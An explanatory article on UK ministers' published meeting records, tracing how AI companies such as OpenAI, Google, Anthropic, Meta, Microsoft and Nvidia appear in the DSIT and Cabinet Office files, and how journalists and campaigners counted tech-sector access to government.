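# What UK ministerial meeting records show about AI companies' access to government

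## What does the government publish about ministers' meetings, and under what rules?

UK government departments publish quarterly lists of the outside organisations their ministers have met. Each list is a transparency release, a file in which a department reports its ministers' or senior officials' outside meetings, gifts, hospitality or travel for a set period. Anyone can download a release from GOV.UK, the government's website, and open it as a spreadsheet. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and oversees the system, has releases for its own ministers going back to at least July 2013.

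For AI policy, the releases are the closest thing to a public record of which companies meet ministers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and their rivals appear in them often, but the records have serious gaps.

### The duty and the guidance

The Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2025), the rulebook that a Prime Minister issues for ministers, requires departments to publish details of ministers' external meetings every quarter (paragraph 8.13). Under the same paragraph, a private secretary (the official who runs a minister's office) or another official should be present whenever a minister discusses government business. A minister who ends up discussing it without an official present, for example at a party or on holiday, should pass anything significant back to the department as soon as possible.

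No Act of Parliament requires this. The Prime Minister issues the Code and is the final judge of whether a minister has broken it, although the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards can open an investigation after notifying the Prime Minister.

New Prime Ministers normally issue their own edition of the Ministerial Code, a practice Argar (2022) called customary in *Ministers*, a parliamentary answer for the Cabinet Office. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*. Three days earlier, the head of the FDA, the senior civil servants' union, had written to him about the Code. The letter, Penman (2026), *Ministerial Code*, assumed that Burnham would publish "your version". He had not done so by early September. The latest entry in the update log for the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2010) was then from 29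 June 2026, when officials restored a missing paragraph to the web text. The edition of 13 October 2025, with Keir Starmer's foreword, therefore still applied.

The Code has only one short sentence on what departments must publish about ordinary meetings, and the details are in separate guidance. In December 2023, Burghart (2023), a Cabinet Office minister, announced in *Government Transparency and Accountability* that the department would put this guidance online for the first time. The new text would take effect in January 2024, call for fuller descriptions of each meeting, and set a target of publishing within 90 days of the end of a quarter. The version described here is the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025), dated 30 January 2025.

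A meeting counts if the minister holds it in an official capacity with a person or organisation outside government. Video calls count, as do phone calls that replace a meeting. In doubtful cases, departments consider whether the minister and the outsider discussed government business or policy, and whether the occasion used government resources. Speeches, tours, conferences and receptions do not count automatically, but they do if the minister had a substantive exchange there and heard people's views on government business.

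Several kinds of meeting stay out:

- constituency meetings, unless they bear on the ministerial role
- most meetings at party conferences, which the Cabinet Office treats as political
- meetings with other public bodies or foreign governments, if no outside organisation is in the room
- meetings about services that a company already supplies to the department under contract
- meetings whose disclosure would engage an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, most commonly those for security, defence, policy-making, the conduct of public affairs and commercial interests

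Under the contract rule, departments leave out a minister's conversation with a technology company about how its contract with the state is going, but they should publish one about trends in the industry.

Departments name the organisation a minister met but not the people who represented it. A reader can learn that a minister met OpenAI, but not whether the company sent its chief executive or a junior lobbyist. The exception is senior media figures. Departments give their names and job titles and list every meeting with them, even purely social ones. For group meetings, such as roundtables or councils, where one entry covers many organisations, departments should list each participant. If that is impractical, they may use a collective label such as "roundtable with UK broadband providers".

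The purpose field gives the subject of the meeting in a few words. The Cabinet Office asks departments to list the key topics and any specific policy or legislation affected, and says they should not normally use phrases like "general discussion" or "introductory meeting". Its example entry, for a visit to the National Space Centre, mentions both the National Space Strategy and UK investment in the sector.

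### From the diary to the published file

On 14 October 2025 Kanishka Narayan met OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Narayan was then a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which held the AI brief. This is the entire entry in the file that DSIT (2026) released the following spring:

| Minister | Date | Name of Individual or Organisation | Purpose of Meeting |
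|---|---|---|---|
| Kanishka Narayan | 14/10/2025 | OpenAI | To discuss AI Regulation and AI Infrastructure. |

Under the guidance, an entry like this starts in the minister's private office, which should log meetings as they happen. The quarter closed on 31 December, and DSIT then had a month to send a full draft, cleared by the senior private secretary, to the Cabinet Office's transparency data team. The team's check is advisory, and the minister or the senior private secretary must clear the final version after the team comments. The minister's own office therefore both writes the description of the meeting and approves the final version. The permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, is responsible for quality and punctuality.

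Number 10 decides when a department publishes its records. The department then uploads them as a CSV file, a plain-text spreadsheet, under a title it may not reword, according to the Cabinet Office's *How to publish ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings*.

DSIT's dataset page dates the October to December file to 24 March 2026, which is 161 days after Narayan met OpenAI. Much of that delay comes from the design of the system. The clock starts at the end of the quarter, so a meeting on 1 October took 174 days to appear and one on 31 December took 83. DSIT was inside the 90-day target, and also inside the fixed deadlines in the current guidance:

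| Meetings held in | Publication due by | Date on DSIT's dataset page |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | end of September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| July to September 2025 | end of December 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| October to December 2025 | end of March 2026 | 24 March 2026 |
| January to March 2026 | end of June 2026 | 3 July 2026 |

The last of these appears to have been published three days late, but the dataset page can show a later date than the actual release. GOV.UK lists the April to June 2025 file as published on 25 September, four days before the date on the dataset page.

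Narayan's entry is fairly good by the standard of the guidance, because it gives two topics, though it names no particular policy or bill. Other entries fall short. In the same file, DSIT described a meeting between Liz Lloyd, another of its ministers, and Google Cloud as "To have an introductory meeting." A DSIT entry for 30 July 2025 lists a meeting between Peter Kyle, the technology secretary until that September, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gives its purpose as "Meeting to discuss AI."

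The layout of the files also affects any count of meetings. In the DSIT (2025) file for April to June 2025, the first session of the AI Energy Council is one row, with Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft listed in the same cell as energy companies and regulators. But the autumn file has ten separate rows for Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, on 26 November 2025, all giving the purpose as industry reaction to the Budget. Microsoft and Amazon have one row each, and the software company Sage has two. The ten rows could represent one call or several. OpenAI is spelled "Open AI" in the spring file and "OpenAI" in the autumn one, so an exact search for either spelling misses entries.

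Departments also correct files after release, so an old download may not match the file now on the site. DSIT (2025) published its January to March 2025 data on 26 June and had revised it several times by 5 August. It changed the dates of three meetings held by Patrick Vallance, the science minister, and deleted a fourth, with the drug company GSK, because he had not attended as a minister.

### Travel, officials and gifts

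Departments publish ministers' overseas travel in a separate file, on the same quarterly timetable. It gives the dates, destination, purpose, means of transport and cost of each trip, and whether a spouse or partner came at public expense. For Kyle's visit to Singapore in June 2025, DSIT (2025) recorded £28,200 in travel costs and £3,900 for items such as accommodation and meals. The people he met are listed in the meetings file, which records two business roundtables on 24 and 25 June with the same stated purpose as the trip.

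Senior officials, meaning top civil servants such as permanent secretaries and directors general, have separate files for meetings, hospitality and expenses. DSIT titled its meetings file "permanent secretary's meetings" until the end of 2023 and "senior officials' meetings" from January 2024, when the wider coverage that Burghart had announced took effect. The file has the same columns as the ministers' meetings file. For example, one row in DSIT (2026) shows that Alexandra Jones met Airbus on 17 October 2025 about "space related issues". The Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials Transparency Guidance* (2024) requires an expenses return from everyone at grade SCS2, roughly director level, and above.

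Special advisers, the political appointees who advise ministers, must declare the gifts and hospitality they receive and their meetings with senior media figures. They do not have to declare meetings with companies, although DSIT described its own advisers' files as also covering "other external parties". A freedom of information (FOI) request is a request for documents held by a public body, made under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The body may refuse the request on grounds listed in the Act.

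Each department used to publish its ministers' gifts and hospitality quarterly. DSIT's files stop at September 2024. That November, the Starmer government revised the Ministerial Code and promised new principles on gifts and hospitality and "improved transparency arrangements" (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2024). The Cabinet Office now publishes a single Register of Ministers' Gifts and Hospitality every month. It covers gifts worth more than £140 that ministers receive or give in their ministerial role, and hospitality above "de minimis levels", for which the Code gives no figure.

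The £140 threshold also applies to keeping gifts. A minister may keep a gift worth up to that amount, but a more expensive one goes to the department unless the minister buys it for its value minus £140.

Gifts and hospitality that a minister accepts as a constituency MP or party member fall under Parliament's registers instead. The Cabinet Office's *Ministers' gifts and hospitality* tells departments that a gift should generally appear in one register, not both. A search for tickets or dinners from a particular company therefore has to cover the parliamentary registers too. If a minister discusses official business over a dinner that a company pays for, the department should record the dinner twice, as a meeting and as hospitality.

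### Which departments matter for AI

From February 2023 to July 2026 the answer was mainly DSIT, whose first meetings file covers April to June 2023. Burnham then abolished it. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, divides the work among three departments:

- **The Cabinet Office** has AI strategy, the adoption of AI across the public sector, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, sits at the centre of government alongside Number 10.
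- **The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport** has online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which works on modernising public services.
- **The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST)** has science and innovation, including support for new technology companies.

Narayan moved with the AI brief. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that he would work from the Cabinet Office, and Narayan (2026) wrote from there to a Commons committee on 23 September as Minister for Artificial Intelligence. His meetings since the move should therefore appear in the Cabinet Office's file. A company with broad interests will be harder to follow than before. For example, if Meta discussed AI regulation, child safety on its platforms and a research investment with ministers, the three conversations could now appear in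 three departments' releases.

The latest quarter with a published meetings file is April to June 2026, which the Cabinet Office has released for its own ministers. DSIT's return for that quarter was due at the end of September, about ten weeks after the department was abolished. In early September, DSIT's dataset page still ended at March 2026, and the fact sheet on the abolition has nothing about who takes over its returns. It is unclear whether anyone published the April to June file, or who did, though it would cover the last full quarter in which DSIT ran AI policy.

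No meetings file yet covers the Burnham government. The Cabinet Office's newest one ends on 30 June, three weeks before Burnham took office, and the July to September files are due by the end of December 2026. The gifts register is published sooner. The July edition of the *Register of Ministers’ Gifts and Hospitality* (2026) came out on 27 August and includes Burnham's first twelve days as Prime Minister.

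## What do the records show about each of the main AI companies?

DSIT's meetings files for 2025 have 35 entries in which a minister met one of the six main AI companies and no other outside organisation. Meta has eight, OpenAI and Google seven each, Anthropic and Microsoft five each, and the chip designer Nvidia three. Google's real total is probably the highest, because seven further entries have no company name and are likely to be Google's. Kyle is the minister in 18 of the 35 entries, 13 of which are from January to March.

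| Company | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (1) | 3 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | 7 (2) |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 5 (5) | 0 (8) | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 7 (17) |
| Anthropic | 4 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 5 (1) |
| Microsoft | 1 (1) | 0 (4) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 5 (7) |
| Meta | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 3 (2) | 3 (1) | 8 (7) |
| Nvidia | 2 (0) | 0 (2) | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | 3 (4) |
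| No name, probably Google | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

In each cell, the first number is the number of entries for that company alone. The number in brackets is the number of entries for group meetings and public events where it appears with others. If two ministers list the same roundtable, both entries count. Google's figures include Google Cloud and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, but not YouTube, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic or the driverless-car company Waymo, which are related businesses that the records list separately. The table covers all of 2025 and leaves out the January to March 2026 file, which DSIT published in July 2026.

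In the web version of the files, nine entries have a blank name column, though the original spreadsheets may still name the organisation. Two of the nine, on 20 January and 31 March 2025, mention Google in the purpose field, so the table counts them as Google. The other seven are probably Google too. Plain "Meta", "Microsoft" and "Amazon" all appear as a minister's only guest, while plain "Google" never does, which suggests that the name was lost when the files were converted. The blanks also appear where one would expect Google. On 16 and 17 September, for example, Kendall discussed the tech sector with Meta, Amazon, the chip designer Arm, the data-centre company Nscale and one unnamed organisation.

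Some companies outside the six had as much contact as some of the six. Amazon, including its cloud business, has nine one-company entries, more than any of the six unless the unnamed entries are Google's. Arm, a British company, has seven, as many as OpenAI. CoreWeave, a US firm that rents out computing power for AI, has five, as many as Anthropic and Microsoft each have.

### Recounting January to March 2025

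The technology news site Tech.eu published its own count for the first quarter in July 2025. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) found 15 meetings between Kyle and seven US companies, up from ten in the previous quarter. A recount from the file that DSIT (2025) published gives the same result:

- Google, four: 7 January (with Debbie Weinstein, its European head), 20 January, 10 February (with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) and 31 March
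- Anthropic, four: 6 January, 10 February (with its chief executive, Dario Amodei), 13 February and 21 March
- Amazon, two: 8 January and 10 February
- OpenAI, two: 10 February (with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues) and 19 March
- Meta, one: 5 February (with Joel Kaplan, its incoming head of global affairs)
- Microsoft, one: 6 January
- Nvidia, one: 21 March

DSIT's later corrections to the file affected only Vallance's meetings.

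The two counts agree only if two of Kyle's other entries are excluded. On 12 March he took part in a question-and-answer session on diversity, which DSIT listed as "Diversity in tech (Google)". On 20 March he attended a large roundtable of academics and executives that included Ruth Porat and James Manyika of Google and David Wehner of Meta. Adding both would raise the total to 17 meetings, with six for Google and two for Meta. Tech.eu did not explain why it left them out, but a reader who wants to know how often Kyle met with a single company would probably exclude them too.

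Tech.eu's headline singled out Google and Amazon, although Anthropic had as many meetings as Google, and OpenAI as many as Amazon. The article quoted Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, who said Kyle should spend his time on British businesses instead. DSIT replied that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector". The file shows that Kyle did meet British companies that quarter, including Arm, BT and Nscale. It also shows that he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the same day.

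The guidance does not require departments to name so many executives, and from April onwards DSIT mostly left the names out. For instance, its two April entries for Kyle's meetings with OpenAI name nobody from the company.

### What counts as one meeting?

The records list three meetings for Kyle on 6 January 2025, with Anthropic, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD. All three have the same listed purpose, a "sequence of high level engagment [sic]" on the objectives of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. DSIT used identical wording for meetings with Google on 7 January and with Amazon Web Services and Nscale on 8 January.

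These could be six separate conversations, as the word "sequence" suggests, but the three companies on 6 January could also have joined a single call. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) partly resolves this, reporting from documents released under FOI that Anthropic's policy chief met Kyle that day. The file itself does not show whether anyone from Microsoft or AMD attended.

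If Anthropic and Microsoft shared a meeting on 6 January, Tech.eu's total falls from 15 to 14, or to 12 if the whole sequence counts as one piece of engagement. Each company's figure stays the same either way, because Anthropic and Microsoft each had one contact with Kyle that day. A count for one company is therefore more reliable than a sum across several, and the 35 entries above may represent fewer than 35 meetings.

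The companies discussed the plan's objectives with Kyle, the cabinet minister in charge, during the week before he launched it on 13 January. Other organisations discussed the plan before the launch with a more junior minister, Feryal Clark, who was then responsible for AI under Kyle. On 9 and 10 January, she discussed it with the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body that studies the social effects of AI), the think tank Demos, the Trades Union Congress and some technology firms.

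### Paris and San Francisco

Nearly half of the 15 meetings took place on two foreign trips. DSIT (2025) recorded in its travel file that Kyle was in Paris from 9 to 11 February for an international AI summit. His meetings on 10 February were with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Arm, the software company Mozilla and the AI company InstaDeep.

In March Kyle went to San Francisco. Tech.eu reported that he met OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia and gave a keynote speech at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. The meetings file has 13 entries for him from 19 to 21 March, mostly for meetings with US technology companies and investors. Nvidia's entry, dated 21 March, has the broadest purpose of any for the six companies that quarter: AI, digital infrastructure, public sector transformation, energy, regulation and UK-US collaboration.

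Kyle also spoke at Nvidia's conference, but the meetings file does not list the speech, which the guidance allows. The file therefore shows only one contact with the company on this trip.

Kyle held both of his first-quarter meetings with OpenAI on these trips. A summit or a visit to California can produce many entries in a few days, so a high quarterly figure may partly reflect the minister's travel.

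### How group meetings change the count

Microsoft appears in four entries for April to June 2025, all for group meetings. Two of these were sessions of the AI Energy Council. DSIT's entry for the first session, on 8 April, lists 17 names, including Microsoft, Google, Ofgem (the energy regulator) and "Corporate Communications and Brand", which looks like part of someone's job title. The stated purpose was to agree the council's terms of reference.

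Google's count changes even more that quarter, from none to eight, or to two and eight if the unnamed entries are Google's. OpenAI has three one-company entries and no group meetings, so it falls from first place to third, or joint third with Meta, when the two kinds of entry are added together.

Neither method is fair to every case. The Energy Council met again on 20 June to discuss how much power the UK's planned computing capacity would need. A seat on a standing body like that, alongside the regulator and the network operators, may be worth more to a company than an introductory call. By contrast, it would be a mistake to count Vallance's entry for 22 April as access for Google. The entry is for an AstraZeneca board meeting and includes "Google" among dozens of organisations, from Nestlé to the American Red Cross, in what appears to be a list of the directors' other posts.

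Duplicate entries and vague labels cause further errors. A roundtable on AI and the labour market on 15 May, which Google DeepMind attended, appears under both Kyle and Clark, so it accounts for two of Google's eight group entries. DSIT also listed a National Engineering Day roundtable on 5 November under two ministers, but while Kendall's entry names Nvidia and Meta AI, Vallance's refers only to universities, research institutes and technology companies. For a Number 10 reception for the AI sector that Kyle attended on 4 February, the name column contains only "AI Event". The numbers in brackets in the table are therefore rough, and too low for some companies.

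All six companies took part in group meetings on copyright. Ministers were deciding how far AI developers could train models on books, music and journalism, and Kyle and the culture secretary set up three plenary sessions for AI companies and the creative industries. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia attended the first, on 16 July, and Google and Microsoft attended the second a week later. Anthropic attended the third, on 16 September, after Kendall had replaced Kyle.

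### What each company discussed

OpenAI's meetings with Kyle led up to an agreement. After the February and March meetings, Kyle met the company twice in April. On 11 April they discussed priorities that might lead to collaboration with the government. On 16 April they discussed AI in public services and AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for new data centres. On 21 July Kyle signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of how the two sides intend to work together. OpenAI's other two entries are meetings with junior ministers. It met Maggie Jones on 29 May about support for businesses and Narayan in October about regulation and infrastructure.

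Anthropic's memorandum of understanding (MoU) came five months earlier. Kyle and Amodei discussed it in Paris on 10 February, and Kyle signed it three days later. On 21 March they discussed AI regulation, public sector transformation and public-private partnership. Kyle met the company again on 30 July. For the rest of 2025, the records list no DSIT ministerial meetings with Anthropic as the only company.

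Kyle's entries with Google on 20 January and 31 March both concern its interest in investing in AI and the digital transformation of government. The DeepMind meetings were more varied. Kyle discussed AI policy with Hassabis, Clark discussed the Action Plan and possible collaboration with the company on 27 March, and Vallance discussed "modelling applications" with it on 7 July. If the unnamed entries are Google's, its meetings also covered AI skills, data-centre infrastructure, copyright and regulation.

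Five of Meta's eight entries mention online safety or the law on online harms, so the total is a misleading measure of its AI lobbying. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and DSIT was responsible for the Online Safety Act as well as for AI. On 11 December, for example, Kendall discussed Meta's wearable technology and the safeguards it needed. Only one entry is plainly about an AI project. On 9 July, Kyle discussed AI fellowships that Meta was setting up with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute.

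Most of Microsoft's contact with ministers came late in the year. Vallance met the company on 8 July about AI adoption. Kendall had an introductory meeting with it on 6 October and a conversation about the Budget on 26 November, and Narayan discussed its recent UK investment on 11 December. Nvidia has only two entries besides the one in San Francisco. It met Clark on 30 January about investment in the UK tech industry and Narayan on 16 September about AI infrastructure.

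### Kendall and her junior ministers

Kendall's first entry as technology secretary is from 8 September 2025, and DSIT (2025) recorded an introductory call with Meta four days later. By the end of December, she had three one-company entries with Meta, two with Microsoft and three of the unnamed ones. She had no one-company entries with Anthropic or Nvidia, though both attended group meetings with her. OpenAI does not appear in her entries.

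The fall in entries began while Kyle was still in office, so it doesn't show that Kendall kept more distance from AI companies than Kyle did. From April until he left in early September, Kyle had five entries with just one of the six companies, or six if the unnamed entry for 24 July was Google. Kendall had five to eight in a shorter period. The first quarter was the exception, with two trips and the launch of the Action Plan.

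Under Kendall, much of the direct contact on AI passed to Narayan. Between September and December, the records list him meeting OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft once each and Meta twice, with no other company named. He saw CoreWeave three times in the same period and also met several smaller makers of AI chips, including Groq, Cerebras and Fractile.

Kyle moved to the Department for Business and Trade, and DBT (2026) lists his meetings from October 2025. The table above does not include that department's files.

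### The Cabinet Office files

The six companies rarely appear in the Cabinet Office's ministerial files for the same period. The file for April to June 2025 lists no meetings with any of them (Cabinet Office, 2025). Pat McFadden, then the department's most senior minister, discussed AI in government with two other US companies, the data-analysis firm Palantir on 17 April and Amazon on 10 June.

The next file has two definite entries for meetings with AI companies, both held by McFadden's successor, Darren Jones. He met Meta on 17 September and Microsoft on 6 October, each time "to discuss technology policy". A third entry, also dated 6 October and with the same purpose, names no organisation and may be another entry missing Google's name. The October dates are odd because the file's title covers only July to September (Cabinet Office, 2025). The file also marks two ministers' returns as "pending",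 so it was incomplete when the department last updated it in December.

Neither file has entries for the Prime Minister, so they cannot show how often Starmer met these companies. The low numbers for the Cabinet Office's own ministers are unsurprising, since DSIT was responsible for AI policy at the time.

### Officials, gifts and hospitality

Companies also meet civil servants, and Google may meet them more often than it meets ministers. The technology news site UKTN (2025) found at least eight meetings between Google and DSIT officials in the officials' records for October to December 2024, more than for any other company. Tech.eu counted ten meetings in total between Kyle and seven companies in the same quarter.

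The officials' meetings were partly about the state's use of AI, and perhaps about selling AI to the state. One was a "chat on AI opportunities and technology in government". In mid-December officials met Anthropic to discuss its work on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and what it could do for public services. One official travelled to meet Google in October 2024 for a dinner and a "strategic dialogue".

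The 2025 files record more contacts of this kind. On 3 April, for example, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, discussed science funding with DeepMind and the investment firm LocalGlobe, according to DSIT (2025). The table above covers only ministers, so it understates the companies' contact with the department as a whole.

The hospitality records have much less on the six companies. UKTN (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI met senior DSIT staff between January and March 2024, but its headline about "wining and dining" named IBM, Scale AI (which supplies training data for AI models) and the investment firm Deep Science Ventures.

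DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2026) lists the hospitality ministers received in February 2026, and none came from the six companies. The largest item was a £100 dinner for Narayan from Freuds, a communications agency. The other two were £30 of food and drink for Kendall and a £50 taxi for Vallance. The list covers only one month and does not include gifts, so it is weak evidence about the companies' general practice.

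## How have journalists and campaigners used the records, and what did they find?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, journalists and campaigners published five large counts based on the transparency releases. Their totals range from 28 to 639, mainly because they measure different things. Reporters also used individual entries as leads for FOI requests. The notes they obtained describe what Kyle discussed with Amazon, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in much more detail than the releases do.

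### Kyle's first six months

The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025) found that Kyle had 28 meetings with people representing or advocating for technology companies in his first six months as technology secretary, from July to December 2024. He met them at a rate nearly 70% higher than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each attended five of the 28 meetings, and Meta attended four.

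The Guardian's count of 28 meetings is, if anything, too low. DSIT's files for July to September 2024 and for October to December (DSIT, 2025) together contain more than 30 entries for Kyle with technology companies, counting group meetings. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta appear in six each. The Guardian did not list the meetings it counted, so the reason for the difference is unclear. It also overstated how many meetings were about "investment" or "opportunities", writing that almost all were, apart from five on online disinformation during that summer's riots. On 9 July, for example, Kyle had introductory meetings with Apple, Amazon, Meta and one unnamed organisation, all about "tech and online safety".

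Critics objected mostly to who was absent from the meetings. Tim Flagg, chief executive of the trade body UKAI, told the Guardian that a handful of global companies could influence Number 10 directly while thousands of smaller British AI businesses went unheard. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, welcomed Kyle's interest in the sector but said he needed to hear "balanced voices". A Labour source replied that Kyle was "clearly working nearly 70% harder than his predecessors", and DSIT issued the same "no apologies" statement that it later gave Tech.eu about the first quarter of 2025.

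Kyle answered the criticism in July at a Google event, where he was announcing an agreement with the company. Kyle (2025) said in *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, "Now, to this crime, I plead guilty." He added that 28 meetings in six months "equates to around twice a week". Over 26 weeks, it is about once a week, so his mistake made the contact sound more frequent than the Guardian had reported.

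He also said that meeting bereaved families, regulators and the creative sector was equally part of his job. The files support some of this. In the same six months he met bereaved families and the children's charity NSPCC twice each, and discussed AI safety and regulation with the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation by a newsletter that covers money and lobbying in politics, reached a much higher total for the same period: 161. It has three parts:

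- 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft
- 47 meetings between those five companies and senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office
- 24 meetings between ministers and two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition

Google had 46 meetings with ministers and senior officials, more than any other company. The total could include some group meetings twice, because companies and lobby groups often attended together. For instance, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Meta and both lobby groups attended a Treasury breakfast on 31 July. Democracy for Sale does not explain how it counted such meetings.

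### Two years of meetings with technology companies

The largest count comes from The Guardian's *Tech Companies' Access to UK Ministers Dwarfs That of Child Safety Groups* (17 January 2026). Its reporters analysed records of more than 11,000 ministerial meetings in the two years to October 2025, under both Conservative and Labour governments. Technology companies and their lobbyists attended at least 639 of them, more than one per working day. Google attended more than 100, while Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian AI company Cohere had 27 between them.

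Organisations and campaigners working on children's online safety attended 75 meetings. X, Elon Musk's social media company, attended 13, more than either the NSPCC or the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up by the family of a girl who died after viewing harmful content online. The foundation's chief executive, Andy Burrows, said the figures pointed to an "incredible power imbalance".

The gap between 639 and 75 is large, but the comparison is uneven because the first figure covers everything a broad industry discussed with ministers, including investment, cloud computing and skills, while the second covers groups with one main cause. Comparing only meetings about online safety would better show whose views ministers heard on that subject.

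DSIT told the Guardian that the meetings covered a wide range of issues, including the implementation of online safety law, and that its ministers also "routinely meet with campaign and civil society groups". Julian David, techUK's chief executive, said regular engagement was normal for a sector so central to the economy. Google said it worked closely with the government to have "a positive and safe impact in the UK".

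The article also has a second set of figures, which is hard to reconcile with the first. It reports "almost 160" meetings with technology companies, more than 100 with organisations seeking copyright protection from AI, and 25 on the child-safety side. The Guardian does not explain what these figures cover. They could be for a shorter period, one department, or a narrower group of companies. It could also be that 639 counts a group meeting once for every company present and 160 counts it only once, but that would contradict the article's claim that ministers met the industry more than once per working day. The 639 figure is safer to cite because it matches the rate in the article's opening.

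### Counting by subject

Two campaign groups searched the records by topic rather than by company. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) found that AI-related meetings rose from 42 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. These figures cover meetings with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. The Scottish meetings total only 103 since 2022, so roughly 400 or more of the 2025 meetings must have involved UK ministers.

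In the Scottish meetings, 63% of the lobbying was for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it, and 9% was about its risks. The group did not publish an equivalent breakdown for UK ministers.

Part of the eleven-fold rise is probably just AI becoming a bigger subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so almost all of the starting year came before the boom, and by 2025 a bank or a hospital supplier might well raise AI with a minister. Better record-keeping may also have contributed. Searches by subject rely on the purpose field, which the Cabinet Office has asked departments to fill in more fully since January 2024. When a meeting touches on AI, the record is therefore more likely to show it now than in 2022.

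*Zoned Out* (2026), by the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption, looked at AI Growth Zones and data centres from July 2024 to June 2026. It found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental organisations. They met two community groups, both after the government had chosen the groups' areas for growth zones. Permanent secretaries and directors general met neither kind of group.

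The researchers searched the returns of 11 departments and sent 40 FOI requests to 18 public bodies over 12 months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a newsletter article by an adviser to the project, reports that the 137 businesses appeared 242 times in ministers' meetings and made up 79.3% of the organisations there.

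The timing of the meetings supports the charity's case better than the total does. As EuropeanPowell noted, research institutes and the Trades Union Congress met ministers only two working days before the launch of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, when they could hardly have changed it. In the three months before a further policy paper on growth zones was published that November, all 30 outside organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses.

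A spokesperson replied that the government wanted to work closely with environmental groups and communities and would "welcome opportunities to hear their views", Bot Mutiny reported. DSIT had earlier told the news site Novara Media, in July 2026, that it had engaged with environmental organisations through correspondence and conferences, according to *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026). It said this "on background", meaning that reporters could use the claim but not attribute it, and told Novara to send an FOI request if it wanted a list.

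Novara sent two information requests, and DSIT refused both, saying that just finding out whether it held the information would take more than 24 hours of work. Smoke then asked 20 large environmental organisations. Nine answered, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, and all nine said they had not been consulted. DSIT has produced no evidence for its claim, but the claim could still be true, because the transparency releases do not cover letters, most conference conversations or meetings with less senior officials.

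### Why the totals cannot be compared

| Investigation | Period | Government side | Outside organisations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, May 2025 | July–December 2024 | Kyle only | Anyone representing the technology sector | 28 meetings |
| Democracy for Sale | July–December 2024 | Ministers, plus senior officials in two departments | Five US companies and two lobby groups | 161 meetings |
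| The Guardian, January 2026 | Two years to October 2025 | Ministers | Technology companies and their lobbyists | At least 639 meetings |
| Transparency International UK | 2025, against 2022 | UK ministers, Scottish ministers and MSPs | Anyone, if the subject was AI | Almost 500 meetings, up from 42 |
| Spotlight on Corruption | July 2024–June 2026 | Ministers, permanent secretaries and directors general | Anyone, if the subject was data centres | 137 businesses, no environmental groups |

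The counting method affects which meetings are included, as two of Kyle's meetings on 5 August 2024 show. His meeting with Meta about disinformation during the riots belongs in a count of meetings with technology companies, but not in a count of meetings about AI. His meeting with Anthropic about AI regulation and the Action Plan belongs in both, but Democracy for Sale's total excludes it because Anthropic is not one of the five companies it covers.

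Meeting counts can therefore be meaningfully compared only within one investigation, such as Kyle's against Donelan's or those for 2022 against 2025. The differences between the 161 meetings of 2024, the 639 in the later Guardian article and the subsequent figure of almost 500 do not show that lobbying quadrupled and then fell.

### From an entry to a document

A published entry gives the minister, the date and the organisation, which is enough to ask for the paperwork. Transparency International UK's database of meetings, Open Access UK, links each meeting to a ready-written FOI request for the agenda, attendees, briefing papers, minutes and related correspondence. mySociety, the charity that runs the FOI website WhatDoTheyKnow, describes this feature in *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists*.

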